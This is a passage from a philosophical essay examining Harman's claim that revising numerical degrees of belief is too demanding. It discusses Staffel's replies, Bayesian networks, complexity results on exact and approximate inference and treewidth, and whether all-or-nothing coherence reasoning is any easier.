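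In Staffel's account, the spectator reaches the new figure from what she knows about racing. She knows how many laps are left and that the cars behind Button will now be faster than his. They are unlikely to all drop out, and the race is unlikely to finish behind the safety car, when nobody may overtake. Together these considerations make it very improbable that Button will finish second. Staffel adds that people in experiments by Jiaying Zhao, Anuj Shah and Daniel Osherson could readily estimate conditional probabilities for unfamiliar events, which suggests that people can produce such numbers on request.

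A reviewer of Staffel's paper pointed out that the spectator may go straight from the news to a new confidence of 0.05, without producing a conditional probability. Staffel does not take a side, because the spectator has to reason from general knowledge either way. But the difference affects what the example shows about conditionalization, which requires a new probability to match an old conditional one. If the spectator had no old conditional probability and makes one up only after hearing the news, almost any new figure could count as following the rule. The rule constrains her only if her earlier knowledge already favoured a low figure, so that she would have given one if asked before she heard the news.

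A person can also produce probabilities without storing them by treating alternatives equally when there is no reason to favour any of them. Staffel credits Alan Hájek with suggesting that some such principle of indifference could often supply the probabilities of the conjunctions Harman worried about. It works well for a person who knows only that one of four unfamiliar horses will win. But applying it directly to the shopper's 2,048 combinations would give each the same probability and so make all eleven propositions independent. Her probability that the shop is open would then stay at one half whatever she learned about the lights, the van or anything else. To avoid this, she must decide which alternatives to treat equally, which requires knowing something about shops.

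### Shortcuts and automatic processing

Harman's argument also assumes that reasoning with degrees of belief means reasoning by conditionalization. Staffel notes that he never argued for this, and she gives two reasons to doubt it. The first is that people often reason from degrees of belief they already have, without new evidence. In her example, Waltraud is choosing between Friday and Saturday for her birthday party and wants as many of her three best friends as possible to come. Each friend is free on exactly one of the two days. Waltraud is 0.7 confident that Franz is free on Saturday, 0.7 confident that Kunz is free on Friday, and 0.6 confident that Hinz is free on Saturday. Franz and Kunz balance each other out, so she chooses Saturday because Hinz is more likely to be free then.

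Waltraud's conclusion matches the full calculation, which gives an expected 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.6 friends on Saturday and 1.4 on Friday. Even this calculation does not require a probability for any combination of friends, because the expected number of friends is the sum of the individual probabilities.

Staffel's other reason is that people may use heuristics, which are simpler procedures that usually give good enough results. Psychologists have found many of these, though they disagree about how good the results are. An ideal reasoner might have to conditionalize, but a person who used a cruder rule would still be reasoning with degrees of belief. This reply exposes a gap in Harman's argument, because an approximate rule may be manageable even if the exact one isn't. But defenders of degrees of belief still have to name such a rule and show that it works for thousands of connected propositions,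 since Harman never denied that people could manage a few.

Staffel further objects that Harman never says how much complexity a mind can handle. Judging by the rules he recommends instead, she thinks he took the limit to be what people can manage consciously, in working memory. Many psychologists distinguish slow, deliberate thinking from fast, automatic processing outside awareness, often called System 2 and System 1, though they disagree about whether these are separate systems or two ways of using the same one. Automatic processing can handle far more data than working memory can. For example, a listener works out what a speaker means almost at once, without consciously applying the rules of conversation. Staffel suggests that people who are bad at mental arithmetic with probabilities may still process degrees of belief automatically.

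Greater capacity in automatic processing would help with ten pieces of evidence, since an unconscious process seems able to store a few thousand numbers. It would not help much with 300. Automatic processing with a thousand times the capacity of conscious thought could cover about ten more propositions, and with a trillion times the capacity it could cover about 40 more. Greater capacity therefore doesn't solve the problem for a mind that stores the full table of probabilities. Staffel's more effective reply is that a mind doesn't need to store the full table.

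### Is automatic processing reasoning?

Some philosophers would answer that automatic processes are not reasoning. Staffel draws this reply from Paul Grice's and John Broome's work on reasoning in general. Grice held that a person who reasons typically has a goal, such as solving a problem, and intends her conclusion to follow from her premises. Broome rejects what he calls the jogging model, in which a person calls some premises to mind, which sets off an automatic process that produces a conclusion. He objects that she would hardly be doing anything herself. In his own account, a person who reasons says the contents of her premises to herself and applies a rule to them to construct the conclusion. If Grice and Broome are right, and people process degrees of belief only automatically, people do not reason with degrees of belief.

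Staffel answers with an example about all-or-nothing beliefs. Waltraud tells you that her fiancé Gottlob is away on business for a few days. The next day, Franz mentions that he saw Gottlob the night before in a restaurant outside the city with another woman. You conclude at once that Gottlob lied to Waltraud about the business trip. You didn't set out to discover whether he was lying, and you didn't choose a rule of inference. Yet this seems a clear case of reasoning, and people draw conclusions this way all the time. Staffel thinks a definition that excludes such cases makes reasoning implausibly rare. She accepts that some reasoning is deliberate, as when someone constructs a proof in a logical system whose rules they have just learned.

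Staffel also doubts that a process must be either automatic or intentional. People speak and drive intentionally, though they carry out most of the movements automatically. Reasoning could work the same way, with a person intentionally considering whether Button will keep his place but weighing laps, speeds and fuel automatically. She finds this view attractive but does not defend it.

The rejoinder fits poorly with Harman's view anyway, since he allowed explicit beliefs to be unconscious. And if Grice and Broome are right about the word "reasoning", people might still have numerical degrees of belief that automatic processes revise. The dispute matters more for Harman's aim of finding principles that tell people how to change their minds. A person can't deliberately follow a rule for a process she neither controls nor observes, the way she can follow the advice not to clutter her mind with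 trivialities.

### Where sensible numbers come from

A person who can make up probabilities when she needs them still has to make up good ones. In the Formula 1 race, the 0.75 that the spectator takes away from Button's chance of finishing second has to go to other drivers, because somebody will finish second. Suppose that before the warning she gave the leader a probability of 0.1 of slipping back to second, the driver in third 0.07 of moving up, and everyone else 0.03 in total. If she rescaled these as in the horse race, the leader's probability of finishing second would rise to about 0.48 and the third driver's to about 0.33. That would be absurd, since Button's fuel shortage does not make the leader more likely to lose first place. Most of the 0.75 should go to the driver in third, who is about to overtake Button. The spectator sees this because she understands how races work, which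 the rescaling rule does not take into account.

Staffel relies on people's ability to apply general knowledge to a particular case, which she thinks nobody can seriously deny. She accepts that it sometimes fails, when a person doesn't know enough to reach a suitable figure. But Harman could appeal to the same ability. Much of what the spectator knows about racing could consist of all-or-nothing beliefs, including beliefs about what is likely, and she could use them to conclude outright that Button will probably lose his place. So the example gives good reason to reject Harman's claim that people could not revise degrees of belief without a huge store of probabilities, but it does not establish that the spectator's confidence was a stored number before or after the warning.

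A further difficulty is choosing which possibilities to consider. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, connects the size of Harman's table with a principle called regularity, which forbids assigning zero probability to any coherent hypothesis. David Lewis defended regularity by arguing that someone who assigns a hypothesis zero probability and learns by conditionalization can never come to believe it, whatever the evidence. But a person who obeyed the principle would need a probability for every coherent possibility, even that she is a brain in a vat. Greco agrees with Harman that people cannot revise so many probabilities. He proposes that they first construct a small set of possibilities for the problem at hand and then apply probabilities only to that set.

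Calculating with four or five possibilities is easy, but the person must have picked the right ones. A spectator who was considering crashes and engine failures but not fuel would have to add that possibility on hearing the warning, and conditionalization does not determine what probability it should get. According to Greco, the difference between open-minded and dogmatic people lies in how they choose which possibilities to consider, before they calculate. He admits that this is hard to formalize.

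Outright beliefs could keep the set of possibilities small, since a person can leave out any that she takes to be settled. But then she has to adjust her remaining degrees of belief to fit whatever she is treating as true at the moment. *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* examines the proposal that people do this by pseudo-conditionalization, temporarily revising their degrees of belief as if they had learned those things for certain. The method keeps a person's attitudes coherent in each situation, but it requires so much computation that it is psychologically unrealistic. Reasoning with a small set of possibilities takes little computation, but deriving that set from everything else she believes by an exact rule can bring back the heavy computation that Harman described.

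A person therefore needs general knowledge in a form compact enough to store and organised well enough to yield suitable probabilities when she wants them. Millgram thinks such a form exists, because most of a person's beliefs bear on any given belief only through a few others, and Bayesian networks take advantage of this.

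## Can probabilities be stored and updated cheaply?

A Bayesian network saves space by recording which propositions bear directly on which others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method in the 1980s, and Millgram uses it against Harman, relying on Pearl's 1988 book. In an early paper, *Bayesian Networks*, Pearl wrote that his study began with attempts to devise a computational model of human inference.

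### One small table for each proposition

A Bayesian network consists of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for a proposition, and an arrow from one node (the parent) to another means that the first proposition bears directly on the second, typically because it describes a cause. Following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Each node has a table with the probability that its proposition is true for each combination of its parents' truth values.

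Suppose the shopper's network has one arrow from "the owner is ill" to "the shop is open" and another from "the shop is open" to "the lights are on". She needs one number for the illness, two for the shop (one if the owner is ill and one if he is well) and two for the lights (one if the shop is open and one if it is closed). That makes five, whereas the full table for three propositions needs seven. She saves two numbers by leaving out an arrow from the illness to the lights. In doing so, she assumes that once she knows whether the shop is open, learning whether the owner is ill would not change her probability that the lights are on.

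She can still find the probability of any complete combination by multiplying one number from each table. Suppose the owner has a 0.1 chance of being ill, the shop has a 0.7 chance of being closed when he is ill, and the lights have a 0.9 chance of being off when the shop is closed. The probability that he is ill, the shop is closed and the lights are off is then 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063. In Harman's terms, her probabilities for combinations can stay implicit.

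A node with no parents needs one number, and each yes-or-no parent doubles the size of the node's table. The whole saving therefore comes from missing arrows. If the shopper put eleven propositions in order and drew an arrow from each to every later one, her tables would need 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,047 numbers, the same number as the full table. But if no proposition has more than three parents, 300 propositions need at most 2,400 numbers, while the full table needs about 2 × 10^90.

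### Updating on three reports

A simple network is enough for many ordinary uses of evidence. Suppose the shopper wonders whether the shop is about to close for good (call this proposition P), and has ten acquaintances who might tell her that it is. Whether P is true affects what each of them is likely to tell her. She assumes that, given whether P is true, one person's report doesn't change the probability of the others. Her network has an arrow from P to each of the ten reports, so she needs one number for P and two for each report. That makes 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 numbers, instead of the 2,047 she would need without that assumption.

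Now suppose that her probability for P is 0.1, and that three acquaintances tell her the shop is closing. Each had a 0.6 chance of doing so if P is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false, so each report is three times likelier if P is true. She calculates

P true, with all three reports: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0216

P false, with all three reports: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0072

new P = 0.0216 / (0.0216 + 0.0072) = 0.75.

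She could also have updated after each report, raising her probability from 0.1 to 0.25, then to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Either way, the result is exactly what conditionalization on the full table would give. She doesn't need separate entries for having heard from three people but not yet from the other seven. The possible reports of those seven drop out of the calculation, because for each person the probabilities of reporting and not reporting add up to 1.

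The answer depends on the assumption of independence. If all three acquaintances were repeating what one customer had told them, the second and third reports would add nothing to the first, and her probability should stay at 0.25. A network can represent this with a node for the customer's claim between P and the three reports. It needs nine numbers for these five propositions, while a full table needs 31. But the shopper can draw this network only if she knows or suspects that the reports have a common source.

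### The grocery shop and East Asian politics

Millgram illustrates indirect relevance with his corner grocery store. His beliefs about the store bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there, so they affect how sure he can be that the paper is an authentic copy of *The New York Times*. Once he has a probability for that, he can ignore his beliefs about the store when he thinks about East Asia.

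Suppose he reads that an East Asian government has fallen. He gives the story a probability of 0.95 if the paper is authentic and 0.25 if it is forged. At first he is 0.99 sure that the paper is authentic, so the story's probability is about 0.94. He then hears that the grocer has been selling counterfeit cigarettes, and his probability that the paper is authentic drops to 0.7. The story's probability becomes 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.74. This is Jeffrey's rule again, and the sum has only two terms no matter how many beliefs he has about the grocer.

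Millgram concludes that Harman mistook the worst case for the usual one. He grants that revising probabilities by conditionalization would be impractical if every belief were directly relevant to every other, but says people's beliefs are not usually like that. He points out that Jeffrey's own illustration of his rule involves three cases, not the eight that Harman's way of counting would give.

Updating is easiest when the network is a tree, in which only one route connects any two nodes. Removing a node from a tree leaves separate pieces, and the evidence in each piece affects that node only through two numbers, one for the case in which the node's proposition is true and one for the case in which it is false. A program can start at the outermost nodes, combine these pairs of numbers on its way inwards, and then work back out. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha say in *Complexity of Inference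 in Graphical Models* that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. Millgram gives a lower figure, the length of the longest path, which is attainable if many nodes can update at once. In a tree of 1,023 nodes that branches in two at every level, the longest path has only 18 steps.

Millgram concedes in his notes that a tree probably could not represent most interesting systems of belief, so realistic cases would need other techniques. He also allows that these techniques may be hard for people in practice even if they are not hard in principle, and that working computer programs do not settle whether they are. Such programs are now common. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, Van der Gaag and Renooij (2025) mention decision-support systems for uses ranging from information retrieval to medical diagnosis. These systems show that a machine can reason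 with many linked probabilities, but the designers of a diagnostic system choose a limited subject and a suitable network in advance.

### Why exact inference can be hard

In 1990, the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of problems for which no known method is fast on every large case. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains the main idea, which is that a network can encode a logical puzzle.

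Suppose a host has 30 possible guests and a list of conditions, each mentioning at most three of them, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". He wants to know whether any guest list meets every condition. To build a network, he gives each guest a node with a probability of 0.5 and each condition a node that is true exactly when the guests it mentions satisfy it. Further nodes join the conditions two at a time, ending with a node that is true exactly when all the conditions hold. No node has more than three parents, so every probability table is small. The final node has a probability above zero if and only if at least one of the billion or so possible guest lists meets every condition. A method that could quickly find the probability of any node in any network would therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

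Cooper's result is about the worst case, so it does not imply that the shopper's network is hard. Nor does it strictly prove that any network needs exponential time. Suermondt and Cooper, in *A Combination of Exact Algorithms for Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, acknowledge that nobody has proved that NP-hard problems require it, and add that some classes of network allow much faster methods. But the result does undermine one reply to Harman, that a mind could store its probabilities compactly and use a general-purpose method of inference to work out the rest. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for Belief Networks Is NP-hard*, explains that networks often reduce the numbers needed from exponential to linear in the number of variables, but that finding the most probable explanation of some evidence is still NP-hard in general.

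### Would approximate answers be easier?

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a probability to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard, so the difficulty remains even though a person rarely needs to know whether a probability is 0.74 or 0.75. Huggins reports that this holds whether the guarantee limits the absolute error (the answer is always within 0.1 of the truth, for instance) or the relative error (the answer is never wrong by more than a certain factor). Randomized methods that are only very likely to meet the standard face the same difficulty, assuming most computer scientists are right about which problems are hard.

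The guest list helps to explain why a rough answer can be as hard to find as an exact one. Suppose exactly one list meets all the host's conditions. Given that the conditions are met, the probability that Ann comes is either 1 or 0, so an estimate within 0.4 of the truth would be enough to tell him which. He could then ask the same question about Bob, Carol and the rest, and 30 rough estimates would give him the whole list. (Simply answering 0.5 every time would never be wrong by more than 0.5, but would not help him.)

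Cognitive scientists who model thought as Bayesian inference have often answered the charge of intractability by saying that minds only approximate the calculations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*, call such claims "mathematically unfounded". They agree that minds probably use various quick and inexact methods, but deny that this alone makes the task manageable, because a task that is intractable to do exactly is not generally tractable to do approximately.

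Their main example is finding the most probable explanation, the combination of hypotheses with the highest probability given the evidence. Finding an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one is NP-hard. So is finding one with a probability of at least q, for any q between 0 and 1. Harman was mainly concerned with a different task, revising the probability of a single proposition, but Dagum and Luby's result covers that task too.

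The difficulty of approximation also depends on what counts as a good approximation. Kwisthout and van Rooij (2013), in *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, distinguish three meanings. Suppose the shopper finds the shop dark, and the best explanation is that the owner is ill, his assistant is on holiday and the electricity is working. A good approximation could be an explanation that is nearly as probable, even if quite different, such as a power cut. It could be one that matches most of the best explanation but is wrong about the assistant, which might make it much less probable. Or it could be the result of a method that usually finds the best explanation. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the others. Kwisthout, in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, adds a fourth meaning,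 that the explanation ranks near the top, and argues that approximation in any of the four senses is intractable in general.

Approximate methods nevertheless often run quickly in experiments and give good answers. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij explain that such methods work well only on inputs for which the task is tractable, while the models are supposed to apply to any input. Anyone who says that minds reason by approximation should therefore identify the situations in which it works. Kwisthout and van Rooij ask for a precise definition of the approximation, a list of the features that are limited in real life, a proof that these limits make the task tractable, and evidence that the limits hold in real situations.

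This is a reasonable demand on a scientific model, but a reply to Harman may not need to meet it. The hardness results concern methods guaranteed to work on every network, and a mind need not have one. Millgram observes that an approximation may be adequate because it is right most of the time, or in most of the cases likely to arise, and that what is adequate depends on its purpose. The shopper could have a way of revising probabilities that fails on the host's puzzle but works well on her own street. Given the hardness results, though, a defender of numerical degrees of belief can't just assume that she has one, and has to say something about how ordinary beliefs are connected.

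### Loops and treewidth

Inference becomes harder when more than one route connects two propositions. A power cut would put out the shop's lights and might also make the owner close, so power, shop and lights form a loop. If the shopper sees that the lights are off, she can't simply pass this evidence back along the arrow from the shop, because a power cut could explain both the darkness and the closure.

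She can deal with this loop by splitting it into two easier problems. She works out the answer assuming the power is on, then assuming it is off, and averages the two answers, weighting each by the probability of its assumption given what she has seen. Suermondt and Cooper (1990) study this method in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*. They call a set of nodes a "loop cutset" if fixing their values leaves a network without loops. A cutset of one yes-or-no node gives two easy problems to solve, ten nodes give 1,024, and 40 give more than a trillion. Finding the best cutset is itself NP-hard, though Suermondt and Cooper give a fast method that finds a small one.

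Computer scientists usually measure how tangled a network is by its treewidth, which Kwisthout and van Rooij loosely describe as the "localness" of its connections. To find the treewidth, one drops the arrowheads and adds a line between any two parents of the same node. One then sorts the nodes into overlapping groups, so that every two linked nodes appear together in some group. The groups must form a tree, and those that contain any given node must form a connected part of it. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the nodes are sorted to make that group as small as possible. An ordinary tree has a treewidth of 1, and the loop of power, shop and lights has one of 2.

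The standard method of exact inference makes a full table for each group of propositions and passes results between groups. The time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the size of the network. For example, 10,000 yes-or-no propositions in groups of at most six would need no more than 64 entries per group, or 640,000 in all. A mind with such a network could easily add many more beliefs, as long as the groups stayed small.

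A network can have a small table for each node and still require large groups. For example, a network could represent whether each of 40 shops in a row on a street opens on each of 40 days, where a shop is more likely to open if it opened the day before and if the shop on its left is open. This gives 1,600 propositions, none with more than two parents, and the tables need only 6,241 numbers, which a person could write in a notebook. But the network forms a grid with a treewidth of at least 40, so the standard method would need a table for at least 41 propositions at once, with more than two trillion entries. The table is this large because there are so many routes between distant propositions that no small set of propositions separates the two halves of the street.

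Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, show that no method could be efficient on arbitrary networks of high treewidth, assuming a widely used hypothesis about how long certain logical puzzles take to solve. They leave open whether some further property of a network could help in particular cases. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue for a stronger conclusion about yes-or-no propositions, using a different hypothesis, about graphs. They conclude that low treewidth is the only restriction on the pattern of connections that can ensure tractable inference whatever the probabilities are.

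Restricting the probabilities can also make inference easier. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, link the hardness of approximation to networks with probabilities very close to 0. Huggins explains that their fast approximation method works if, for each proposition, the highest probability it can have given its parents is not too many times the lowest, and likewise for its negation. The host's puzzle doesn't meet this requirement, since every condition is certain to be true or false once the guests are fixed. Ordinary beliefs often don't meet it either. For example, a shop that has burned down is not open, and a man in Paris is not behind the counter in London. So the method suits a person weighing unreliable reports better than one whose evidence includes strict rules.

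### Are everyday beliefs loosely connected?

Nobody has mapped the network of all of a person's beliefs, so the case for low treewidth is indirect. Kwisthout and van Rooij cite machine learning research, which finds that keeping treewidth low helps prevent overfitting, or fitting the accidents of past data so closely that one predicts new cases badly. Because people also seem to avoid overfitting, Kwisthout and van Rooij suggest that human networks may have low treewidth too. This is a sensible conjecture, but people might avoid overfitting in other ways, such as by relying on simple rules that don't involve networks.

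Some everyday inferences are also easier than the general problem because of the circumstances in which people make them. Kwisthout and van Rooij mention work on how a listener infers what a speaker is trying to communicate. In a Bayesian model of the task, the inference is tractable if one goal is much more probable than the others and the speaker has few other aims. These conditions fit a shopper who points at the milk and looks at the grocer better than they fit a diplomat, who may have many aims at once.

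Working out what other people know can take a lot of computation. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) discusses a result about people who learn by watching what others do. Suppose the shopper sees a line of neighbours walk past the shop without stopping. Each may have seen something through the window, or may only be following the people in front. To draw exactly the right conclusion, she may have to consider every combination of what they might have seen. If each neighbour could have seen one of two things, six neighbours give 64 combinations and 40 give more than a trillion. The problem is tractable for some patterns of who watches whom, but the shopper has no control over which pattern she faces.

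Even the grocery store and East Asian politics may have more than one connection. If a trade dispute has stopped imports of rice, an empty shelf in the store is evidence of the dispute, whatever the newspaper reports. An empty shelf could also mean that the grocer is careless, and a careless grocer is more likely to sell a forged newspaper. The network now has a loop. One loop adds little computation, but a person who knows a lot about the store, the neighbourhood and international trade could find many. She could simplify the network by ignoring the weaker connections, usually without harm. But when three acquaintances repeated one customer's story, a missing connection made the difference between a probability of 0.25 and one of 0.75.

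Recent models of human learning tend to include limits on memory and computation from the start. *Path-dependent Program Induction Under Resource Constraints Explains Human Sequence Learning* (2026) models people who learn a sequence by finding a short program, or set of instructions, that would produce it. Bayesian inference over all possible programs would be intractable, so the model favors programs that take up little memory and limits how much it searches and revises earlier steps. Such a model can fit people's behavior without assuming that they come close to the exact Bayesian answer. It still uses probabilities, but it allows for limited memory, as Harman wanted.

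A tractable method could still be too slow for a person. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) distinguishes how time grows with the size of a problem from whether an answer arrives in time for the task. An exponential method is fast enough for the shopper's four or five possibilities, but a method whose time grows only in proportion to the number of beliefs may be useless if it has to go through all of them before she crosses the road. Treewidth is mainly relevant to how time grows, and only experiments on people could determine how quickly a brain would carry out the steps.

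Harman's count of stored probabilities therefore does not rule out explicit degrees of belief, since a few thousand numbers can replace a table too large for any mind to store. Revising those numbers takes little computation as long as each belief affects most others through a few intermediaries. If any belief may bear on any other by many routes at once, inference takes exponential time, just as storage took exponential memory in Harman's argument.

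## Is all-or-nothing reasoning easier, and does difficulty settle what is rational?

Harman rejected numerical degrees of belief because revising them would take too much memory and computation. His own method of revision should have to pass the same test. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman describes reasoning as a search for the best overall view, in which a person balances conservatism against coherence. Conservatism means that she changes her view only when she has a positive reason, and then as little as she can. Coherence is at least partly a matter of explanation, so she tries to explain more and leave less unexplained.

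Harman uses "explanation" broadly enough to cover many implications. One of his daughters told him that Aaron was her cousin because Aaron's father was Harman's brother. She was explaining why this is true, not what caused it. Suppose the shopper believes that the lights are on and that if they are on, the shop is open. These beliefs also explain, in Harman's sense, why it is true that the shop is open, though the lights do not cause it to open. Accepting this conclusion adds a belief, which conservatism counts against, but makes her view more coherent by connecting her beliefs.

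To apply this method, a person needs a way to compare a gain in coherence with the size of a change. Feldman points out that Harman doesn't explain in his book how to evaluate the coherence of a whole set of beliefs. Coherence could depend on the number of intelligible connections, or on the ratio of intelligible connections to unintelligible ones.

### Counting beliefs and explanations

Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987), in *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, tried out the simplest measure, which is to count, with a rule that a person may not accept more new beliefs than new explanations. This rule would not allow the shopper's inference. She gains the belief that the shop is open and an explanation of it, but she also comes to accept that her two earlier beliefs imply this conclusion, which makes two new beliefs and only one new explanation. The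 paper therefore counts only beliefs that need explaining, and a simple logical step like hers does not, because it is intelligible at once.

The revised rule has a loophole. Someone who believes P could accept any unrelated Q by also accepting "P if and only if Q". She could then use P to explain Q and Q to explain P, which gives her two new beliefs and two explanations. Harman and his co-authors close the loophole by banning circular explanations.

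The rule fails for an ordinary inference. Albert tells you that Jack is a philosopher, and you infer that Albert says so because he believes it and wants you to know. You have two new beliefs, one about what Albert believes and one about what he wants, but only one new explanation, so the rule forbids an inference that is often reasonable. Harman and colleagues consider saving the rule by adding a background belief about why people normally say things, but they give it up because people often infer an explanation without any prior belief about what normally happens.

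They instead propose a test for a whole set of linked explanations. Anything you already accept or find obvious is "OK". If a fact is OK, so is whatever explains it, and if everything that explains a fact is OK, so is the fact. The set is acceptable only if everything in it, including the links, is OK. For example, Albert's remark is OK because you heard it, so the belief and desire that explain it are OK too. They call this test trivial to check.

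The test is easy partly because competing explanations can all pass it. Albert might instead believe that Jack is a plumber and want to mislead you. That would also explain his remark intelligibly, so it passes too. You still have to choose the best explanation, and Harman and his co-authors leave open how to measure which is best. The number of candidates can also grow quickly. If Albert makes ten remarks and each has an honest and a dishonest explanation, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. You can't always judge the remarks one by one, because if Albert lied about Jack, it is easier to explain his other remarks as lies.

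The authors also disagreed about whether counting was likely to work. They allowed that a person might have to give some propositions and explanations more weight than others. These weights would not be probabilities, and nobody would need one for every combination of beliefs, but they would still be numbers attached to beliefs, which Harman had hoped to avoid.

### How hard are consistency and coherence?

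Harman counts consistency as part of coherence. A set of beliefs is consistent if they could all be true together, and checking them in pairs is not enough. The shopper might believe that the grocer or the baker is open, that the grocer is closed, and that the baker is closed. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not.

One general method is to go through every combination of truth and falsity until one makes all the beliefs true. For n independent propositions there are 2^n combinations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which someone has only 140 logically independent beliefs. The search then covers about 1.4 × 10^42 cases, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes these cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form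 only 9,730 pairs. The larger figure is 2^140.)

Cleverer methods avoid many of these cases, but none is known to be fast for every set of beliefs. Millgram notes that even when the beliefs involve only words like "and", "or" and "not", checking their consistency is the original NP-complete problem. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. The host who wants to know whether any guest list satisfies all his conditions faces this problem. Real beliefs also involve words such as "all" and "some", which Millgram presumes makes checking them harder still.

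Mutual support may be harder to measure than consistency. Harman says coherent beliefs support one another, and Millgram pictures them as points joined by links. Each link has some chance of failing, because one belief can be true while the belief it supports is false. Suppose the shopper's belief that it is a weekday supports her belief that the milk is fresh by two separate routes. The shop usually gets a delivery on weekdays, and it is usually busy then, so old milk sells out. If each link holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, each two-link route holds with probability 0.81. At least one route then holds with probability 1 − 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.96.

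If deliveries also attract customers, there is a fifth link between the two routes, and she can no longer treat them as independent. The direct method is to go through all 32 combinations of links holding or failing. With 40 links, there are more than a trillion combinations. Computer scientists call this problem network reliability and have shown that it is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard"). The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, where a proposed solution is quick to check. For example, the host might want to count the guest lists that meet his conditions. Anyone who could count them would also know whether there were any, so a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one.

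Harman could object that he never put probabilities on the links between beliefs. In his notes, Millgram considers measures of coherence that don't use probabilities. A person could count the steps between beliefs and rate a set as more coherent when the distances are shorter. This is quick to calculate, but it gives a high score to a set in which every belief connects only to one central belief. She could instead look for the smallest number of tightly connected groups that covers all the links. This comes closer to what people mean by coherence, but it is again NP-complete. Millgram suspects that every measure will either be too hard to compute or fail to measure coherence. But his survey is short, and his argument depends on his guesses about what Harman meant.

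This difficulty also undermines Harman's argument from memory against what he calls the "foundations theory", the view that people must keep track of their reasons. Millgram answers that a computer can do this easily. It records which beliefs support which, and when it deletes one, it also deletes any belief left without support. Keeping such records is hard for people in practice, but measuring coherence is probably hard in principle, so if we choose between the theories by difficulty, we should prefer the foundations theory, which Harman rejected.

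### Lowering the standard on both sides

Harman can reply that his rule covers only inconsistencies that are immediate or that people recognise, and noticing these doesn't require searching through 2^n cases. He also says that a person who notices a contradiction, but sees no easy way to remove it and lacks the time to work out the best response, should sometimes accept it and try to keep it fairly isolated. He recommends this to most ordinary people when they meet a paradox. Removing the contradiction might mean giving up too many other beliefs, which would conflict with conservatism.

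A defender of degrees of belief can reply in the same way. If the shopper is 0.7 confident that the shop is open and 0.4 confident that it is closed, she may notice that these add up to 1.1 and correct them. She need not search her other beliefs for every hidden violation of the probability rules. Exact probabilistic inference is NP-hard in general, but so is a complete check for consistency, and neither she nor someone with all-or-nothing beliefs has to attempt the general problem. Harman later treated the two standards alike. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011) points out that formal logic describes which propositions are consistent and probability theory describes which assignments are coherent, but neither is a theory of what anyone should believe.

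Millgram doubts that Harman is entitled to settle for an approximation to coherence. Suppose some quick method gives roughly the same results as a full test of coherence, and call what it measures "shmoherence". Harman gave up the foundations theory because it was too hard and adopted an easier substitute, so by the same reasoning he should give up coherence for shmoherence. Harman could agree, since he was looking for rules that people can follow. But then he would have to explain what shmoherence is, and he could not object when others replaced exact conditionalization with something easier.

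Harman's task would also be manageable if people improved coherence only locally, among the few beliefs they are thinking about. Millgram replies that making one part of a person's view more coherent may make the whole less coherent, because the effects of a change depend on distant connections. He adds that Harman made justification depend on how well a belief fits with "everything else one believes". Millgram's objection matters less if people only need to repair the problems they notice, but it shows that a series of sensible local repairs need not lead to a coherent view.

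The two kinds of reasoning still differ in how much memory and work they require. A mind with 300 all-or-nothing beliefs needs 300 entries, plus whatever it stores about how they are connected. A Bayesian network with at most three parents per proposition needs up to eight times as many, which a brain could presumably store. Revising degrees of belief may be the greater burden. When the shopper learns that the lights are on, she can add one or two all-or-nothing beliefs and leave the rest alone. If she has degrees of belief, she should become slightly more confident that the owner is well, that there was a delivery and that the milk is fresh. She can ignore the smallest of these changes, but she then needs a rule about which changes are worth making, and that rule would resemble Harman's conservatism.

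Treating a likely proposition as settled also shortens calculations. In an example from *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, you are wondering whether it will rain during a tennis match. You are 0.48 confident that the match is in New York, 0.48 that it is in Boston and 0.04 that it is in Los Angeles. The chance of rain is 0.7 in New York, 0.9 in Boston and 0.1 in Los Angeles. The full calculation gives a 0.772 probability of rain. If you take it as settled that the match is not in Los Angeles, you can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8, which is close enough for most purposes.

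Outright belief may not be the only way to save this effort. Palmira, in *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, mentions Alexander Dinges's argument that credences can simplify reasoning too, and rounding 0.04 down to 0 would shorten the calculation just as much. *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* proposes that people have outright beliefs about which propositions influence which, and that these beliefs make updating credences tractable by supplying the structure a Bayesian network needs. All-or-nothing reasoning therefore seems easier in many everyday cases, but Harman's argument requires a bigger difference, between a method that people can use and one that no mind could.

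### From "too hard" to "not required"

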